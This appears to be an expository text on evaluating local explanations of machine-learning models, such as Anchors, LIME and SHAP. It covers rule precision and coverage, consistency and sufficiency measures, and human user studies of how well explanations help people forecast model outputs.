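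Overwriting fields breaks the relations between them. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone who earns less than 25,000 unless they have a guarantor. Only 4% of all applicants have a guarantor, but 30% of low earners do, because the bank's staff advise them to find one. Anchors tests the rule "if income is below 25,000, the model refuses" by writing low incomes into ordinary rows. Since 4% of those rows have a guarantor, the rule passes with an estimated precision of 96%. Among real low earners, its precision is 70%. Drawing more copies would make the 96% estimate more exact but would not reveal the problem.

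Ribeiro and colleagues checked their rules on real test data, using three kinds of model on each of three tabular datasets. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and fell below 95% in only two of the nine cases. The altered copies were therefore a decent guide on average for these datasets, though individual rules may have done much worse.

For text, the result depends on the software. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the official code replaces words with a placeholder for an unknown word, whereas the 2018 paper describes replacing them with similar words. The copies can then be meaningless sentences, and a classifier's output on them is weak evidence about its output on real reviews.

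A rule made of patches from one photograph of a beagle can't match any other photograph, so it has no held-out precision. Its 95% precision describes how the model treats collages, some of which put parts of the beagle underwater or in the sky.

Coverage is ambiguous in the same way, because the 2018 paper defines it over altered copies but reports it for real test data. In the code that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, each word outside the rule has a 50% chance of being replaced. If coverage is the share of copies that keep the rule's words when those words can be replaced too, a two-word rule covers about a quarter of the copies, even if hardly any real reviews contain both words.

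### Giving a linear formula a coverage

To compare rules with LIME's linear formulas, a researcher has to give each formula a region where it applies. In their 2016 experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a formula as covering every input within a certain distance of the one it explained. Increasing this distance raises coverage and usually lowers precision, so varying it traces a precision–coverage curve. For the rules, they got a curve by varying the precision required in the search.

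Each model combined 400 decision trees. One used US census records (the Adult dataset) to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. The other predicted whether a hospital patient would return within 30 days, later, or never. At every level of coverage, the rules were more precise than the formulas. The formulas did particularly badly on the hospital data, which had more features. The researchers attributed this to distance being less informative when there are many features.

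They also chose the two rules for each model that together covered the most inputs. These covered 65% of the Adult data and 81% of the readmission data, with high precision. The researchers note that both models behave simply over much of their input space, which suits rules. A rule can also cover a lot if the model gives most people the same output, because a rule that predicts this output is fairly precise even without conditions and can stay short.

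In 2018 the comparison was fairer to LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues had found that distance was a poor way to decide where a formula applies. They now simulated two kinds of user. One applied each formula to every input. The other used it only when its predicted probability exceeded a cut-off, which the researchers tuned until LIME's precision equalled that of the rules. They trained the models on balanced versions of the data:

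| Data and model | Precision, rules | Precision, LIME everywhere | Coverage, rules | Coverage, LIME with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Adult, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Adult, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
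| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

At equal precision, LIME covered more than the rules in five of the nine cases, so the rules' clear win in 2016 was probably partly due to the distance threshold. But a person with only the formula couldn't use LIME this way, because they wouldn't know which cut-off to choose. The researchers found the cut-offs by looking at the test data, and the values ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between models on the same dataset. Experiments with people, such as the one in the same paper, are needed to test whether people really apply rules more accurately.

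### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures that work for explanations in general. Write e(x) for the explanation that a method gives for input x. Both measures are probabilities that another input x′ gets the same output as x, and they differ in which inputs x′ they consider:

Consistency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ receives the same explanation as x)

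Sufficiency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′)

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah", with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency is measured over the other photographs with the same explanation. Sufficiency is measured over every photograph that contains a zebra, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

Sufficiency generalises rule precision. For an if-then rule the two are identical, and averaging sufficiency over all inputs gives the average precision of the rules. Sufficiency can also be measured for other explanations, as long as someone can check whether they apply to a new input. For example, "this case resembles case p" can be checked if resembling means being within a set distance of p. LIME's formulas have no such test, so Dasgupta and colleagues study only their consistency.

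The researchers ran Anchors twice on the Adult record of a 38-year-old man in farming, for whom the model predicted an income of 50,000 dollars or less. The first search demanded a precision of 0.5 and the second 0.95. They then examined both rules on the test set:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| People who received this rule as their explanation | 2,364 | 53 |
| Of these, predicted to earn 50,000 or less | 2,364 | 53 |
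| Consistency | 100% | 100% |
| People who meet the rule's conditions | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of these, predicted to earn 50,000 or less | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Sufficiency (precision) | 95% | 98% |

The looser rule has 389 exceptions, but none of them affects its consistency, because Anchors gave those people other rules. Anchors looks for a rule that fits each person's own output, and a rule that predicts low income with 95% precision doesn't explain a high-income output.

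Sufficiency is therefore more useful than consistency to someone who wants to predict the model. She can check whether a new applicant meets a rule's conditions, but she can't know which rule Anchors would give that applicant without running the model. SHAP has perfect consistency because its contributions add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same explanation must have the same output. Yet SHAP did worst of all when researchers applied its explanations to neighbouring irises and pictures.

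Both measures need other inputs that match an explanation, and very specific explanations have none. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator scores such explanations as zero. When they "explained" film reviews by highlighting every word, both estimates were 0%, although the true values are 100%. They also prove that if all explanations are different, no finite sample can distinguish a method with 100% sufficiency from one with 50%. Anchors scored 61% for sufficiency on the same reviews. Some of the shortfall may be due to untestable rules, since 44% of the reviews had an explanation that no other review shared.

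The scores also depend on the population in the test data. An explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this by splitting the Adult data at random into two populations, with about three quarters of the low earners in the first and about three quarters of the high earners in the second. Of four methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population (93%) and SHAP in the second (89%).

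### Claims that are true because they are vague

People often draw general conclusions from a few explanations. Someone might see that a sentiment classifier gave the word "memorable" a SHAP value of 0.48 and conclude that very positive words push its output strongly upwards. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, propose turning such conclusions into rules that a computer can test. Here the rule would be: if a word is at least as positive as "memorable", its SHAP value lies between 0.479 and 1. They score rules on three measures:

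- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies. For this rule it is 1.6%.
- Validity is the share of those words whose value really lies in the predicted range.
- Sharpness is 1 minus the probability that the value of a word drawn at random from the whole dataset would lie in that range.

Widening the range raises validity but lowers sharpness:

| Predicted range | Validity | Random words in range | Sharpness |
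|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 3.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| −1 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first range, which comes from a single example, is almost always wrong. The second is right nine times out of ten, but 71.4% of all words have values in that range, so knowing that a word is very positive adds only 19 percentage points. The third range can never be wrong because all the values lie between −1 and 1, and its sharpness of zero shows that it is uninformative. Sharpness serves the same purpose for ranges as the share of refusals does for the bank's rule.

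Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing nine rules that together covered every word. On new sentences, the rules had a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%, so random words would have fallen within the ranges about 74% of the time. They call this a crude understanding. They had also expected stop words such as "the" and "of" to have values within 0.05 of zero, but only 64% did.

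Validity concerns the SHAP values, not the classifier's outputs. A valid rule helps a reader predict the next explanation, but that explanation may or may not help her predict the classifier's output.

### The price of precision

Extra conditions usually make a rule more precise, but they also make it narrower. For the man in farming, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 increased precision on real records by 3 points and cut the number of people covered by 77%. The stricter rule includes a condition on survey weight, an estimate of how many people a record represents, which has no obvious bearing on pay.

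The trade-off is worst near the model's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning more than 50,000 dollars. Almost any change to his record would have reversed the prediction, so Anchors needed nine conditions to reach the required precision, including his age, race, marital status and occupation. The rule shows that the case was close, but it applies to few other people. The researchers suggest that a LIME formula might be more informative here, although readers may apply it too widely.

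Anchors is supposed to return the broadest rule that is precise enough. Lopardo and colleagues report that the default code instead returns a short rule, which was also the aim in the 2016 paper. Computing coverage can take a lot of computation, and it requires a body of texts that may not be available. Shorter rules tend to be broader, but not always. "Has been bankrupt" is a single condition and might cover 1% of applicants, while "income is below 30,000 and debt is above 10,000" has two conditions and might cover 15%. When several rules qualify, as often happens if the model is confident, the code picks one at random, so the same applicant could get a broad rule on one run and a narrow one on the next.

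Precise rules can also contradict each other. Suppose one rule predicts approval and another predicts refusal, and each covers 120 held-out applications with six exceptions. Any application that meets both rules must be an exception to one of them, so at most 12 applications can meet both. This limit holds only for the data used to measure precision, so two rules that reach 95% on altered copies may conflict more often on real applications. When rules conflict, Ribeiro and colleagues would alert the user and perhaps require higher precision.

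Zhou and colleagues decide in advance how to resolve conflicts between rules, either by ranking the rules or by keeping only the values that both allow. For example, if verbs should have values between −0.4 and 0.4, and strongly positive words between 0.3 and 1, a strongly positive verb should have a value between 0.3 and 0.4. The second method doesn't work when one rule predicts "approve" and another predicts "refuse", because no decision satisfies both, so rules about a model's decisions need a ranking or a warning.

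Finding rules for language models is slow because the model must be queried on each altered copy of the input. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) speeds up the search by reusing earlier results. It stores a broad, imprecise rule from partway through each search. For a new input, it takes the rule stored for the most similar earlier input and replaces the rule's features with the closest ones in the new input, so "best" in one review might become "nice" in another. It then adds conditions until the precision is high enough. When the language model Llama 3 8B classified film reviews, this reduced the average time per explanation from 513 seconds to 59. For four smaller classifiers and an image model, the search was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast.

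The faster search finds slightly worse rules. With Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and average length rose from 4.3 conditions to 5.4. With Gemma 2 2B, another language model, coverage on one dataset fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues define coverage and precision over altered copies, so these figures don't measure how the rules perform on real reviews. They also report setting δ to 0.6. Unless this is a misprint, the guarantee is very weak, because by their own definition a rule then needs only a 40% probability of reaching the precision threshold, compared with 95% in the original experiments.

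### Covering many inputs with a few explanations

A single precise rule seldom covers many inputs, so someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour in general needs several. The broadest rules may overlap, so a set that includes a narrower rule can cover more inputs. Suppose rule 1 covers 120 applications, rule 2 covers 100 and rule 3 covers 60. Rule 2 shares 90 applications with rule 1, and rule 3 shares none with either. Rules 1 and 2 together cover 130 applications, while rules 1 and 3 cover 180.

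Finding the best set of K rules is too slow when there are many to choose from. The usual shortcut is to keep adding whichever rule covers the most new inputs, which always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues select anchors this way. For the boosted trees that predicted rearrests, a random rule covered 4.8% of the test data on average, while ten well-chosen rules could cover about half of the inputs.

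Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use the same idea for image classifiers. One of their two kinds of explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to preserve the model's output. For instance, "harbour" explains the output "ship" if the network still classifies the picture as a ship after the researchers erase every other concept from its internal representation. They group images on which the model behaves in the same way, such as all the deer that it classifies correctly, and define

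Maximum Coverage@K = the largest number of images in the group that any K explanations can account for.

A group could have thousands of explanations, but a few accounted for most of the images. The researchers compared three ways of erasing concepts. In each of the four groups in their main results, five or fewer explanations covered every image with at least one of these methods. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones, but broad explanations were not always sensible. In another of the models, one of the five broadest explanations for correctly classified ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage".

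Maximum Coverage@K has no matching measure of precision. Each group contains only images with the same output, so the score doesn't show how often the same concepts lead to a different output elsewhere. Individual explanations covered a smaller share of the images when the researchers mixed several groups, which suggests that each explanation is specific to one kind of behaviour. But to find out whether "harbour" is enough for a new picture, someone has to erase the other concepts and run the network again, and by then they already know the output they wanted to predict.

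## How is human precision measured?

A computer can work out a rule's coverage and precision without anyone reading the rule. To forecast the black-box model f with it, a person also has to notice when the rule applies, apply it correctly, and hold back when it doesn't apply. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues named three quantities that capture how well people manage this:

- Human coverage is how often people think they can forecast f's output.
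- Human precision is how often those forecasts are correct.
- Effort is the work of understanding the explanation beforehand, or of making each forecast.

If a person sees n test inputs, predicts the model's output on k of them and gets c right, their human coverage is k/n and their human precision is c/k. Human precision is undefined if the person makes no predictions.

Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough to need no separate explanation. A reader can work out the output for any input, so coverage is usually complete and experimenters only have to measure precision and time. Explanations of single outputs hold for only some inputs, so Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to let people decline to answer. They required high precision and accepted lower coverage in order to explain complex models. They wrote in 2018 that people hardly understand a model if they repeatedly think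 they know what it will do but are wrong.

### The Anchors user study

The 2018 paper on Anchors includes an experiment that measured all three quantities. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. Each student worked with the Adult census data and the rearrest data, which are records of released prisoners. They got LIME formulas for one dataset and anchors for the other. With each dataset, a student

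1. browsed ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then forecast its output on ten random test records;
2. saw one explanation, then forecast ten more;
3. saw a second explanation, then forecast another ten.

The researchers told the students to forecast only when they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The students later worked with a system that answers questions about pictures. For each of two pictures, they forecast the system's answers to 20 questions, choosing among five common answers, before seeing an explanation and again afterwards. The explanations were similar in size, with at most five terms in a LIME formula and one to five conditions in an anchor.

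Each cell gives human precision, human coverage and the average seconds per forecast:

| | Adult | Rearrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8% / 79.6% / 29.8 | 83.1% / 63.5% / 35.7 | 61.5% / 39.8% / 18.7 | 68.4% / 30.8% / 13.9 |
| One LIME formula | 68.3% / 89.2% / 28.5 | 98.1% / 55.4% / 24.6 | 57.5% / 71.5% / 8.6 | 76.3% / 54.2% / 11.1 |
| One anchor | 100.0% / 43.1% / 13.0 | 97.8% / 24.6% / 14.4 | 93.0% / 31.9% / 5.4 | 98.9% / 27.3% / 3.7 |
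| Two LIME formulas | 89.9% / 78.5% / 37.8 | 72.9% / 63.1% / 24.4 | | |
| Two anchors | 87.4% / 62.3% / 10.5 | 95.8% / 45.4% / 19.2 | | |

With one anchor, the students' precision was at least 93% on every task. With one LIME formula, it ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%. The worst result came from the first picture, where students answered more often with the LIME formula (coverage rose from 40% to 72%), but their precision was slightly lower than without it. Ribeiro and colleagues had predicted this kind of mistake. In one of their examples, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight because it occurs in "not bad", and a reader might then expect "not" to make other sentences positive too.

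Students applied the instruction to answer only when "very confident" loosely. Before they saw any explanation, they answered on 80% of the Adult records, and only 55% of those answers were right. Random guessing between the two possible outputs would have been right about 50% of the time.

Students also took 37% to 67% less time to make a forecast with one anchor than with one LIME formula, and many commented that a rule was easier to apply than a set of weights they had to add up. Part of the difference may come from abstention, if the timing included "I don't know" answers, because students can quickly see that a record fails a rule's condition.

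In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors to LIME, and 24 thought they would be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but had been more precise with anchors when tested, so asking people how well they can predict a model's behaviour cannot replace testing them.

The samples are small. If half of the students saw anchors for the rearrest data, they were shown 130 test records in total and made predictions for about 32. A precision of 97.8% on 32 predictions is good evidence that anchors rarely misled these students, but it isn't enough to show whether precision was higher with anchors or with LIME, which scored 98.1% on the same data.

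Human coverage can also differ greatly from the rule's coverage. For boosted trees, an average anchor applied to about 10% of the Adult test data and 5% of the rearrest data, but students shown one anchor made predictions for 43% and 25% of cases. They may have seen unusually broad rules, or they may have drawn on the ten predictions they had browsed at the start, in which case some of their correct forecasts came from those predictions rather than the anchor.

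### Why precision needs coverage beside it

Suppose Ann and Ben each see 40 loan applications and predict whether the bank's model will approve them. Ann answers 24 and gets 21 right, so her precision is 87.5%. Ben answers all 40 and gets 30 right, so his is 75%. Ann's precision is higher, but if she had guessed the other 16 at even odds, she would have got about 8 right, for a total of about 29, one fewer than Ben.

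This doesn't prove that Ben understands the model better. People who choose "I don't know" may still have a useful hunch, and if Ann had got 10 of the 16 right, her total would have been 31. Her precision alone doesn't show which of them understands the model better, because she chose which questions counted towards it.

The same calculation changes the picture of the Anchors study. Multiplying precision by coverage gives the share of all test records that students forecast correctly. (The products are approximate, because the published precision seems to be an average over students, who answered different numbers of questions.) The "with guesses" columns add half of the records on which students abstained:

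| | Adult: right | Adult: wrong | Adult: with guesses | Rearrest: right | Rearrest: wrong | Rearrest: with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 44% | 36% | 54% | 53% | 11% | 71% |
| One LIME formula | 61% | 28% | 66% | 54% | 1% | 77% |
| One anchor | 43% | 0% | 72% | 24% | 1% | 62% |
| Two LIME formulas | 71% | 8% | 81% | 46% | 17% | 64% |
| Two anchors | 54% | 8% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 71% |

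Students with LIME made more correct forecasts than students with anchors in all four comparisons and on both pictures (41% against 30%, and 41% against 27%). When guesses are added for the cases where students made no forecast, each method has more correct forecasts in two of the four comparisons. Anchors clearly kept wrong forecasts down. They never led to more than LIME did, and on the Adult data one anchor led to none, while one LIME formula led to errors on 28% of the records.

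Whether higher precision makes up for fewer forecasts depends on how harmful a mistake is. If each correct forecast scores 1, each abstention 0 and each wrong forecast −w, Ann gets 21 − 3w and Ben gets 30 − 10w, so Ann scores higher when w is above 9/7, or about 1.3. An auditor who will accuse the bank of discrimination based on her forecasts should set w high. Someone choosing which applications to examine more closely could set it near zero. For the Adult data with one explanation, anchors beat LIME when w is above about 0.6. For the rearrest data with one explanation, both groups made so few errors that anchors would win only if w were in the dozens.

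Telling people the penalty for a wrong answer in advance would also define "very confident". If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses w, a person who thinks she has a probability q of being right gains q − (1 − q)w on average by answering, so she should answer only if q is above w/(1 + w). This threshold is 50% when w = 1 and 90% when w = 9. Without such a threshold, a cautious person and a bold one who understand the model equally well will get different precision and coverage.

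### Three later designs

Liu and Zhang (2022) used the same two measures to test REX, an improvement to Anchors. An anchor for text lists words but not their positions. In one of their examples, a classifier rates "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative, and Anchors explains both outputs by the presence of "never" and "fails". REX adds positions, so the first explanation also requires "fails" to come directly after "never", and the second requires it to come later.

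The participants were 19 computer science undergraduates who had studied machine learning but had never used an explanation method. In each of five tests, they saw a sentence, the classifier's output and explanations, then predicted the output for ten new sentences by answering "positive", "negative" or "I don't know". On average, precision was 87.3% and coverage 68.8% with positions, compared with 48.3% and 43.9% for ordinary anchors. Both measures were higher with positions, so no choice of w can reverse the result. Multiplying precision by coverage gives the share of sentences the students predicted correctly, which was about 60% with positions and 21% without.

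In the 2018 study, people with anchors were right at least 87% of the time, but in Liu and Zhang's study they did slightly worse than chance, and on one of the five tests their precision was only 18.1%. The test sentences probably explain the difference. Liu and Zhang made them by deleting, swapping and replacing words, so many differed in length from the original, and an anchor applies only to sentences of the same length. In 24.8% of all answers, students applied an ordinary anchor where they should have chosen "I don't know". A list of words doesn't show this length restriction, so the misuse is a real weakness of the explanation. But REX builds its explanations from sentences altered in the same way as the test sentences, which gave it an advantage that it might not have on sentences people actually write.

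The published version, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *ReX*, extends the method from three models to six and adds a form of SHAP to the original two explanation techniques. It again reports that the added positions help people understand how models behave.

*Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* allowed participants to abstain but reports a single accuracy figure for each method. The 41 participants, most with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics, predicted whether a model would call two sentences similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar, or chose "can't say". Each participant answered 30 questions, made up of ten sentence pairs that each appeared three times with different explanations. Participants were most accurate, scoring above 80%, when they saw three analogies, which are other sentence pairs with the model's output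 for each. Always picking the majority output among the analogies would have scored 40%, so participants were doing more than counting labels.

A single accuracy figure depends on how "can't say" answers are counted. If a person gets 20 of 30 questions right and 4 wrong and chooses "can't say" on 6, her accuracy is 67% if abstentions count as errors and 83% if they are left out. Counting them as errors means that "can't say" lowers her score as much as a mistake, so she might as well guess. The 83% figure is her human precision, and it has the same problem as Ann's.

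Two other features of this design affect how willing people are to answer. The explanations based on important words also stated a category for the pair in question, so participants had no need to choose "can't say". One participant reported just clicking on the stated category. Each pair also came up three times, so people could carry an answer over from one question to another. One participant went back and redid the first ten questions after gaining practice.

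In the loan study in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, the researchers assigned 30 data scientists from three technology companies to three groups of ten. Each group saw a summary of a random forest that predicts whether people will repay their loans, produced by MAME, Two Step or SP-LIME depending on the group. Every summary divided applicants into four clusters and showed each cluster's important features and average predicted probability of repayment. Participants kept their summary in view while they considered ten new applicants, each described by 22 financial features. For each applicant, they picked the most similar cluster and then guessed the probability, rather than the category, that the forest would output, in steps of 5%. They had no option to abstain.

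With MAME's summary, people found the right cluster in about 7 of 10 trials, compared with fewer than 3 with the other two methods. Random guessing would give 2.5. Their guesses of the probability with MAME had the lowest mean squared error of the three methods, about 0.036, so a typical guess was off by about 19 percentage points (√0.036 ≈ 0.19).

The MAME paper calls this error very low, but whether it is depends on how much the forest's outputs vary. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing 50% every time would have a mean squared error of 1/12, or 0.083, and people with MAME would have done much better. If they were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the same guess would have an error of only 0.013, and people with MAME would have done worse. The comparison with the other two groups shows that MAME's summary was the most useful of the three, but measuring how much it helped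 would have required a group with no summary.

### Recording how sure people are

Allowing "I don't know" as an answer loses information, because it doesn't distinguish a person who is 55% sure from one who has no idea. A tester can instead require an answer to every question and ask how confident the person is in each one. The tester can then sort the answers from most to least confident and compute the precision of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, which gives a curve of precision against coverage.

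Ben answered all 40 questions, so a curve would allow a fair comparison with Ann. Suppose 22 of his 24 most confident forecasts were right. At Ann's coverage of 60%, his precision would be 92%, higher than hers. If only 18 of those 24 were right, his precision at that coverage would be 75%, the same as over all 40, so his confidence would not help predict when he is right. Ribeiro and colleagues drew curves for simulated users in 2016 and pointed out that nobody could know the real curve for LIME without experiments on people. The 2018 study tested people but recorded only one point on the curve for each condition.

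Newer studies often require participants to make a prediction for every input. In *VisionLogic* (2025), for example, participants study explanations of an image classifier, then predict its output for images shown without explanations. Everyone's coverage is therefore 100%, which makes their accuracies directly comparable, but without confidence ratings researchers can't tell lucky guesses from knowledge.

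In January 2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reported on 28 people who forecast GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With GPT-4's explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If these people had been free to abstain, they would probably have answered many more questions after reading the explanations, with little improvement in accuracy. A study that treated coverage as a benefit in itself would then have counted their unjustified confidence in the explanations' favour.

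A probability forecast combines the answer and the confidence in one number. The person gives a probability p that the model will approve the application, and the tester scores it by squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the model approves and 0 if it refuses. Someone with no idea can say 0.5, which always gives an error of 0.25, so nobody needs an "I don't know" option. A person also minimises her expected error by reporting the probability she believes. If she is 70% sure of approval and says 0.7, her expected error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. It rises to 0.25 if she says 0.5 and to 0.30 if she says 1.

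Suppose Ann assigns a probability of 0.875 to the outcome she expects on each of her 24 applications and 0.5 on the other 16. Her mean squared error is (21 × 0.125² + 3 × 0.875² + 16 × 0.25)/40 = 0.166. If Ben assigns 0.75 to all his forecasts, his error is (30 × 0.25² + 10 × 0.75²)/40 = 0.188. Ann's error is lower because she can tell which outputs she can predict and Ben can't, even though he would get one more forecast right on average if she guessed the other 16. If Ben could also separate his 24 best forecasts, with 22 of them right and an even chance on the rest, and set his probabilities to match, his error would fall to 0.146, below Ann's.

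The loan study also used squared error, but for a different purpose, to score people's guesses of a probability that the forest had output. A guess of 50% could mean either that the person was sure the output was near 50% or that they had no idea what it was. Squared error measures how far off people were, but not whether they knew it. Asking for a range as well as a single number would distinguish a confident guess of 50% from an uncertain one.

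Squared error doesn't account for effort, so testers also need to time people. On the Adult data, students who had seen two LIME formulas got about 71% of all records right, the highest share in the Anchors study, but they took 38 seconds per prediction. With two anchors, they got 54% right and took 10.5 seconds per prediction. Someone checking a few loan decisions would probably prefer the formulas, but someone checking a thousand might not have time to use them.

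## Do explanations improve people's forecasts?

Hase and Bansal (2020) describe their study as the first to isolate the effect of explanations on people's forecasts. It combined a no-explanation baseline, balanced test inputs and explanations that didn't give away the output. People had to answer every question, so a narrow explanation couldn't score well by letting them skip some, as anchors had in the 2018 user study.

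### Film reviews and census records

Hase and Bansal randomly assigned each of 32 undergraduates to one dataset and one kind of explanation, and ten students came back to try another combination. This produced 39 tests and 2,166 forecasts, split almost evenly between forward and counterfactual simulation. One dataset consisted of sentences from film reviews, which a neural network labelled positive or negative. The other was the Adult census data. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

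- LIME, with five features and their weights.
- Anchors.
- Decision boundary, a series of edits that turns the input into one with the opposite output, with the model's score after each edit.
- Prototype, the stored example that the model treats as most similar to the input, with the features that matter most to the match.
- Composite, a combination of the other four.

Before seeing explanations, students forecast 62.7% of outputs correctly on the reviews and 70.7% on the census records. Each cell below gives the change in percentage points once they had explanations, with the 95% margin of error. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets:

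| Explanation | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

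Only two of the twenty effects can be told apart from zero: LIME on census records (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Both could be due to chance, since about one result in twenty would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no explanation had any effect. A strict correction for twenty comparisons would require p below 0.0025, which neither result meets. With 39 tests, there were also only about four people for each combination of data and explanation, and margins of error computed from so few people tend to be too narrow.

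The other eighteen results don't show that the explanations were useless. Anchors on film reviews, for example, could have done anything from lowering accuracy by 8 points to raising it by 11. A real improvement of 5 points, which many developers would welcome, could easily have gone undetected in any cell of the table.

Across all five methods, weighted by the number of forecasts, the average change was about zero in the forward test and a gain of about 6 points in the counterfactual test, where every method showed a gain. Memory may explain the difference. In the counterfactual test, students could see the explanation while they predicted what an edit would do. In the forward test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, and some said this was hard. Practice is another possible reason, because students answered the same questions twice, but they also did so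 in the forward test and didn't improve there.

LIME and anchors can explain any model, but Prototype is itself a neural network that classifies inputs by comparing them with stored examples. A bank would have to replace its existing model to use Prototype.

In one question, the model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept the funny moment. LIME's weights showed that "funny" and "moment" drove the positive rating, which suggested that the rating would stay positive, and it did. Among students with LIME or Prototype, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

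In another question, the edit changed "a bittersweet film" to "a teary film", among other things, and the rating flipped to negative. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied and gave no hint of what would happen. An anchor shows what is enough to produce an output, which doesn't tell a reader what would reverse it. LIME gave every word a tiny weight, which suggested that no edit would matter much. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct, and none of the methods improved on the baseline.

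Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in forecasting accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on census records. Composite explanations were among the highest rated, but there is no clear evidence that they improved students' forecasts.

### Maps of what matters in a photograph

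The most common explanation of an image classifier is an attribution map, which colours the parts of a picture according to how much they contributed to the output. Colin and colleagues tested six ways of making such maps in 2022, on three tasks chosen to represent different uses:

- Detecting a bias, with a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background.
- Learning an expert's strategy, with a classifier that tells apart two families of plants by their leaves. The researchers chose families that differ in subtle features such as veins and leaf margins, not in overall shape.
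- Understanding failures, with a classifier that often confuses kit foxes and red foxes. Half of the pictures shown were ones it had got wrong.

About 30 people worked in each condition of each task. They studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs, then forecast its outputs on seven new pictures, and did this three times. The new pictures had no maps, but participants could look back at the ones they had studied, so they didn't have the memory problem that Hase and Bansal's students reported. One group saw no maps. A control group saw maps of what stands out visually in the picture, computed without the classifier, to account for the possibility that a coloured map simply makes people pay more attention.

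After 5, 10 and 15 training pictures, the researchers divide accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them. They combine the three ratios into a Utility score.

On the husky task, people who saw Grad-CAM maps scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without maps. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average to the published Utility score of 1.34. A Utility of 1 means the maps made no difference.

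Each cell gives the average accuracy over the three rounds, then the Utility. Asterisks mark methods that did significantly better than no maps:

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% / 0.95 | 76.7% / 1.02 | 56.1% / 0.94 |
| Saliency | 65.6% / 1.06 | 84.8% / 1.13* | 60.0% / 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% / 1.15 | 83.4% / 1.11* | 58.7% / 0.98 |
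| SmoothGrad | 74.0% / 1.20* | 85.0% / 1.13* | 55.6% / 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% / 1.34* | 82.6% / 1.10 | 53.7% / 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 74.9% / 1.22* | 82.6% / 1.10 | 55.4% / 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% / 1.06 | 79.6% / 1.05 | 56.7% / 0.95 |

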